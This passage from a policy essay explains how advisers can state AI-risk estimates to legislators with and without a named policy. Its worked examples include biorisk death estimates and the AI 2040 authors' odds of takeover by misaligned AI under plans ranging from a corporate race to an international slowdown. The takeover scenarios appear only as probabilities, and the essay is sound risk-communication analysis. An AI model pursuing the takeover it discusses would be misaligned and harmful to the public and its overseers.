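| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

In the model, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at around $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. That is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm." Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths.

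These are estimates of the harm AI would add, so they are only an upper limit on what safeguards against AI misuse could prevent. They are also medians of many simulated runs, but an official making a decision would normally want the average, which a few runs with very high death tolls pull upward. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range of 1,200 to 305,000 implies an average of nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about four times the median.

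The assumed death toll matters just as much. The biorisk study defines its epidemic as one that kills more than 100,000 people, so its 0.85 points equal at least 850 expected deaths a year. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people if it took off, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. At 2.5 million deaths, 0.85 points would equal 21,250 expected deaths a year. An adviser who gives only expected deaths should therefore also state the assumed toll.

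### Loss of control

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems and how severe the result would be. In the Delphi study, a large panel estimated that policy might reduce a closely related risk, misalignment, from about 17% to 9%. But these figures include any catastrophe from AI with unintended goals, even one that causes only financial losses.

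In an older survey, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people working on AI safety and governance gave a median estimate of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, or about 25% without a directed effort to prevent it. As with Ord's two figures, the 15-point gap understates how much risk the effort could remove, unless the effort is certain to happen. If it were 75% likely, it would have to remove 20 points to bring the overall estimate down to 10%. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

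The most detailed recent comparison comes from the group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends that the US and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In a supplement, co-author Eli Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under several plans, assuming that each begins in early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reprints the estimates, along with the range of odds that five of the scenario's authors gave for each plan actually happening:

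| Plan | Risk of AI takeover | Odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|
| D: Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 75% | 25–50% |
| C: The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| C+: US regulation buys time, with measures such as export controls | 55% | 8–25% |
| B: The US sabotages China's program and uses the time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| A: Countries agree to a slowdown they can verify | 28% | 3–15% |

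The international agreement lowers the estimated risk from 75% under the race to 28%, a reduction of 47 points, or 63%. Domestic regulation lowers it by 20 points if the alternative is a race, but by only 5 if the leading company would have slowed down anyway. To estimate how much its own law would reduce the risk, a legislature has to forecast what companies would do without the law.

The agreement is also unlikely to happen, so a lobbyist can't claim the whole 47-point reduction in risk. Making the agreement 10 percentage points more likely, and the race 10 points less likely, would lower the overall risk by 4.7 points.

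Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he was confident that the agreement is substantially better than every other plan in the table. The other authors disagree mostly about what would happen without the agreement. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under the agreement, but from 10% for Kokotajlo to 55% for Ryan Greenblatt under the race. The agreement therefore removes at least 60 percentage points of risk by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

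Nine months earlier, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had put the risk of takeover at 7% under his most ambitious plan and 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The plans may not account for all of that 68-point difference. Which plan is followed depends partly on how much companies and governments care about the danger, and the worlds where they care most may be safer for other reasons, as with any policy that people adopt only in certain circumstances.

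These estimates come from a few people who had already concluded that AI is extremely dangerous and were recommending one of the plans. They are a useful example of the reasoning because a critic can dispute each figure, but they can't replace a broad survey.

### Comparing the designs

| | Saeri and colleagues | Williams and colleagues | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 34 to 163 experts per risk | 46 experts, 22 forecasters | One author |
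| Policy | Unspecified "pragmatic" efforts | Two sets of safeguards | Several described plans |
| Event | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm by 2030 | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | AI takeover |
| Example | 21.5% to 12% | 1.25% to 0.4% | 75% to 28% |
| Share removed | 44% | 68% | 63% |

The biorisk figures assume that governments and companies adopt strong, specific measures, while the Delphi experts may have imagined weak ones. The last row therefore doesn't show that safeguards against epidemics work better than other AI policy.

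Naming a policy makes an estimate more useful to a government, because somebody can check whether the measures exist and are enforced. But it also makes the estimate narrower. The biorisk figures can't be used to judge a law that covers only some of the companies selling genetic material, and they would be out of date if a more important danger appeared. A vague scenario is better for comparing 24 risks at once, which was the main purpose of the Delphi study.

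In each case, the same people estimated the risk with and without the policy. This matters because people differ widely in their general level of worry. If one group had answered the first question and another group the second, a few more pessimists in one group could have hidden the effect of the policy. AI researchers' median answers differed between two wordings of the extinction question, which shows how easily this happens.

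However, people who see both questions can guess that the second answer should be lower. In the Delphi study, the average severity rating fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The reductions were similar for risks as different as environmental harm and cyberattacks, which suggests that some experts may have subtracted a standard amount instead of considering how each risk would change. Researchers could test this by also asking separate groups that each see only one scenario.

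None of these estimates accounts for the costs or side effects of the policy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about either, or about which mitigations would work. Lifland estimates that sabotage under Plan B removes 25 percentage points of takeover risk compared with the race, but the scenario also describes a high risk of war. A government that considered only the AI risk would overlook this.

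A government can at least work out how much the safeguards against epidemics would be worth. At about $8 million a death, the 850 to 21,250 expected deaths amount to a loss of between $7 billion and $177 billion a year. A package that cost $20 billion a year, counting both compliance and lost research, would be well worth the money at the top of that range but not at the bottom. If AI hasn't yet given novices the ability to cause an epidemic and the total risk is 0.2%, perfect safeguards would be worth at most $2 billion to $42 billion a year.

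## How to word an estimate for an official

Adviser A could tell a committee that the risk is 11%, 20% or 5% and be honest each time. To keep the three apart, A can always give them together, along with the guess about politics that connects them:

> If governments add nothing to the laws and practices in place on [date], I put the chance of [event] by [date] at **[risk with nothing new]**. If they pass and enforce [named policy], I put it at **[risk with the policy]**. I think there is a **[chance of the policy]** chance that they will. My overall forecast is therefore **[overall forecast]**.

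Suppose the policy is a law that requires companies to get a license before they train the most powerful AI models. A would write:

> If governments add nothing to the laws and practices in place on January 1, 2027, I put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2040 at about 20%. If they pass and enforce the licensing law, I put it at about 5%. I think there is a 60% chance that they will. My overall forecast is therefore about 11%.

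An official can check the last number, since 40% of 20% plus 60% of 5% is 11%. Adviser B's version would give 12%, 10%, 50% and 11%, and the official would see that B expects the law to lower the risk by only two percentage points.

The check can fail if governments are more likely to act where the danger is greatest. In the earlier example of dangerous and safe worlds, the form would give an overall forecast of about 12.8%, but the adviser's forecast was 10.8% because the law passed mostly in the worlds where it removed the most risk. An adviser who expects this should replace "therefore" with a sentence explaining the gap.

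Governments may also do something else. If A expected a 50% chance of the licensing law, a 20% chance of a weaker law that leaves a 12% risk, and a 30% chance of nothing new, the forecast would be 10.9%. The advice would then need a separate sentence about the weaker law.

### Hubinger's estimate in the same form

Evan Hubinger's estimate from September 2026, over 10% within a decade, leaves most of the form empty:

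> If governments and companies add nothing to what they were doing in September 2026, I put the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at **____**. If they carry out **____**, I put it at **____**. I think there is a **____** chance they will. My overall forecast is **____**.

His ">10%" could go in the first blank or the last, so an official should first ask which he means. If 10% is the risk with no new policy, and he sees an even chance of a policy that would halve it, his overall forecast is 7.5%. The official would then ask which policy he had in mind, how much risk would remain with it, and how likely he thinks the policy is.

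An adviser also needs to ask which event an estimate refers to. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported Hubinger's estimate as the chance that AI "could" kill everyone. He had just used that phrase himself, so he may have meant the chance that AI becomes able to do it, though he more probably meant the chance that it actually does. At the same 10%, the first is a much weaker claim than the second.

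### Shorter versions

Anyone who objects that four numbers are too many for a hearing is right. A legislature about to vote needs only two of them:

> I think the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is about 20 in 100 if Congress adds nothing to current law, and about 5 in 100 if Congress passes this bill and it is enforced.

Legislators don't need a witness to guess how they will vote, so the 60% can go, and the 11% goes with it. A briefing note has room for everything, and its readers may include officials who plan for emergencies and need the overall forecast:

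> The estimated risk by the end of 2040 is 20 in 100 if nothing new is done after January 1, 2027, and 5 in 100 if a licensing law is passed and enforced. The overall forecast is 11 in 100, assuming a 60% chance that the law is passed and enforced.

When a reporter asks "What is your p(doom)?", A can answer the question and still state the assumption:

> The risk is about 11% by 2040, but that assumes governments will probably act. If they do nothing new, it's more like 20%, and with a strong licensing law it's about 5%.

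Some AI safety researchers would rather be asked what minimum policy would prevent extinction. That question makes people discuss what to do. But policies reduce risks without eliminating them, and one critic asked whether "prevent" meant a risk of 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

A participant in an online discussion of these estimates suggested another wording for a listener who hears "5%" and concludes that everyone must accept it. The adviser would explain that she puts the risk at 5% if people take the danger as seriously as she expects, 1% if they take it somewhat more seriously, and under 0.1% if they take it as seriously as she thinks they should. She would add that she and the listener can help make that happen.

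This wording suits audiences who can add to an effort already under way, such as donors and researchers. The 5% already allows for what others will probably do, so readers can't dismiss it by saying that somebody will surely act. The wording suits a legislature less well, because starting from the overall forecast understates the effect of its vote, and because a legislature can't vote to take something "somewhat more seriously."

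The same participant noticed that an estimate of the risk if nobody acts can also mislead. "If humanity won't take this seriously, the risk is 10%" is consistent with a 10% risk even if humanity takes it very seriously. Adviser B's position is close to that, so the hearing version needs both figures.

### Fixing the event and the condition

The phrase "an AI catastrophe by 2040" is too vague to settle a disagreement. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) asks for forecasts as precise as the contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi, where people bet on events, and lists five things every forecast must specify. His example is a biological disaster. The last column applies his list to A's 20%.

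| | Abaluck's example | Adviser A's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI offers GPT-7 to software developers generally before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Governments add no AI laws to those in force on January 1, 2027, and companies react as they choose |
| Outcome and threshold | A biological incident that kills at least 1 million people | At least a tenth of humanity dies, or people permanently lose control of AI |
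| Date | By June 1, 2029 | By December 31, 2040 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of AI | Access to GPT-7 was necessary or contributed substantially | It would not have happened without advanced AI |

Abaluck also specifies the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and checking the identity of customers who make them. Without the last row, a natural pandemic that killed a million people would count as the prediction coming true. But somebody has to judge what caused the disaster, and A should name that person or panel too.

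Abaluck wants such forecasts to trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as "evaluators," with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would separately forecast the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the company carries on as planned. If the probability passed a threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. They would lift the pause when the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

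The trigger works only because the forecast assumes that the company carries on. Suppose regulators pause work when the forecast risk reaches 2%, and the risk of carrying on is 3%. The pause brings the actual risk close to zero. A forecast that allowed for the pause would therefore drop below the threshold, and regulators who followed it would lift the pause and bring back the 3% risk. A forecast of the risk *if work resumes* stays at 3% until something about the work changes. It also avoids the problem that no self-consistent forecast existed for the government with a sharp threshold.

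Abaluck concedes that AI forecasters are still less accurate than superforecasters, although the best now roughly match the median member of the public. He would use superforecasters as a supplement and first test the evaluators on frequent events, such as release dates and small security incidents. He thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, but he leaves the choice of lower thresholds to other work.

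He suggests that regulators might use the highest of the separate risks as a headline figure. That could understate the danger, since three independent risks of 4% give an 11.5% chance that at least one happens.

A forecast for the current plan can show regulators that something has to change, but not what to change. Abaluck accepts this and adds that any rule's effect would depend heavily on its details. His trigger therefore provides something like A's 20%, and a legislature would still need the 5%.

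The fact that a condition is met can also be evidence about other things, as the passage of a law can. A company might skip the safeguards because its own tests showed that the model was harmless. A forecast conditional on skipping them would then understate the harm that a more dangerous model would do without safeguards. Evaluators who could read the test results would mostly avoid this error, because they would already know what the company knew.

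### What readers take from the numbers

Medical researchers have done much of the testing of how people read statements about reduced risk. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives a standard example. If screening lowers the number of women who die of breast cancer from about four in 1,000 to three, saying that it "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" makes it sound very effective.

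Officials respond differently to relative and absolute figures for the same change in risk. In 1995 Fahey et al. published the results of a postal questionnaire sent to 182 members of English health authorities, who helped decide which programs to fund. It gave the results of breast screening and heart rehabilitation in four ways: the relative reduction in risk, the absolute reduction, the share of patients who avoided the event, and the number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one event. Members were significantly more willing to fund both programs when they read the relative reduction. The effect was larger for screening, where the outcome is rarer. An adviser on AI should expect a strong effect, because the yearly chance of most catastrophes is small.

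The wording of a risk also affects doctors' choices. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* describes a survey that asked family doctors to imagine being a 55-year-old woman. Of 132 doctors offered a drug that would halve their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, 68% said they would take it. Of 136 offered a drug that would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% said they would. In another example, about a man at higher risk, the figures were 86% and 16%. But the second wording in each pair used absolute instead of relative figures and also described survival instead of death, so the survey can't show how much each change mattered.

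An adviser could likewise say that A's law "cuts the risk by three quarters" or that it "raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 95%." Both statements are true, but a lobbyist for the law would probably choose the first.

Members of the public may even prefer the relative version. *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects* reports a trial that randomly assigned 770 adults to one of six descriptions of what statins do for heart disease. When asked about all six, 51% preferred the relative reduction.

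People can like a format without understanding it well. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites a review which found that people judged a treatment more accurately from the percentage risks with and without it than from the relative risk reduction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write material for patients, says the usual layouts show either the two total risks side by side or the change alone, and describes a variant that shows the starting risk and then the change. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* summarizes a review covering health professionals, policymakers and consumers, which found that people understood "15 out of 100" better than "15%." The hearing sentence follows this evidence by giving 20 in 100 and 5 in 100 together.

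Critics had long worried that numerical probabilities would make decision-makers overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* and found that those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. It is hard to say whether this would help with AI, because officials might disagree about whether the risky action is passing an expensive law or going without one, and gathering information takes time.

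The worry was justified when the professionals made the estimates themselves, because using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. An agency that asks its own staff to fill in the four blanks should train them first.

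An adviser who wants to write "unlikely" should put the number next to it, because the word alone can be misunderstood. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) compared the official vocabularies of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence with vocabularies based on evidence about how people use such words. Readers understood the evidence-based ones better.

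None of these experiments tested whether people mistake the risk of inaction for a prediction, which is the mistake that matters most here. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning legislative staff to read A's "11%," the hearing sentence or the full form, then asking what A expects to happen and how much the risk would rise if the committee dropped the law. The right answers are 11% and 9 points. Staff who saw only the hearing sentence might well say that A expects 20%, and if many did, that sentence would need another clause.

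### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

Better wording can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. Gold points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting such an event.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more,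 while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good record on other subjects can't settle who is right about a rare danger, because someone who greatly overstates such dangers could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the other is better, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

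Narayanan and Kapoor also think that policymakers misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor's deepest objection is that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and "a forecaster feels that it's 10%" isn't one. They would accept forecasts with a clear account of the method and evidence, forecasts of milestones such as economic effects, and policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk.

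A reader replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is reasonable for expensive or intrusive laws, but it is a view about who should bear the consequences of an error, and an official could reasonably disagree.

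An expert who declines to give a number is still judging the risk. Scribner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks any guess is a wild one but also calls AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." That comparison is a rough estimate, and it is useful for deciding which danger to spend money on.

An official can also use the form without trusting the figures, by working backward from the cost. Suppose the licensing law costs $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would kill at least a million people, which at $8 million a death is a loss of at least $8 trillion. The law is worth its cost if it removes more than 0.25 percentage points of risk a year. A's 15 points by 2040 come to about one point a year, so the law would be worth its cost even if A's estimate were three or four times too high. B's 2 points come to about 0.14 a year, which isn't enough. If the catastrophe would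 kill two million people, the threshold falls to 0.125 points, and the law is just worth its cost on B's figures too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds for numbers given without reasons, and it is strongest when credible estimates fall on both sides of such a threshold. It doesn't show that an official is better off without the numbers, because the official would still have to decide whether the law reduces risk enough to justify its drawbacks.

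### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes changing what officials ask for. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. If you judge only from the three sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much you don't know.

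For AI risk, Lohn would ask an expert to divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the evidence for. Plausibility is everything except the evidence against. The probability is the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together. A's 20% and 5% could then look like this:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
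|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Licensing law, untested | 2% | 38% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Licensing law, well tested | 4% | 76% | 20% | 24% | 5% |

The two versions of the law have the same probability, but an official should treat them differently. If nobody has tried a similar law, the government should probably pay for trials and review the law early. If other countries have tested one for years, the government can spend the money on enforcement instead.

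An official who compared only plausibility would conclude that the untested law makes matters slightly worse, since the figure rises from 60% to 62%. Journalists would probably also report "62% plausible" as "62% likely."

The arithmetic is harder when officials combine estimates from different experts. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another 20%. If the rest of each expert's belief is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling disagreement. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable, and that they have had more practice with probabilities.

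He doesn't ask officials to give up probabilities, only to add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Those questions are worth adopting without the rest. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, likewise separate the probability of a judgment from the analyst's confidence in it. A could add a line to the briefing note:

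> The evidence for all these figures is thin. I would not be surprised if the 20% should be 10% or 40%, and many informed people would put it below 1%.

### Who chooses the baseline and the policy

An adviser who wants a law to pass can choose a comparison that makes it look more effective. A's law lowers the risk from 20% to 5%. If A compared it with a future in which companies drop their voluntary precautions, the starting risk might be 30%, and the law would seem to remove 25 points. An opponent could assume that governments will react strongly to the first serious accident, start from 12%, and conclude that the law removes only 7 points. Someone could honestly make any of these comparisons, and a listener who hears only the reduction can't tell which one the speaker used.

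Stating the baseline helps, but the objection still applies as long as the adviser chooses the baseline. A legislature could have an office like the Congressional Budget Office list once a year which AI laws and company practices count as "nothing new," before anyone estimates a bill's effect. Advisers who thought that baseline unrealistic could add a second one, but they would have to use both for every bill.

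An estimate that names a policy is still a prediction, though some object that it turns advice into advocacy. A senator could accept that the risk is 5% with a particular law and still vote no because the law costs too much or protects large companies from competition. But an adviser who picks the policy also decides what the committee will discuss.

The committee can fix this by naming the policies itself. It can ask each adviser to fill in the form for every bill under consideration, including those the adviser opposes, and for any cheaper alternative its staff suggest. Advisers will still favor some bills, but the committee can question them about their figures for the others.
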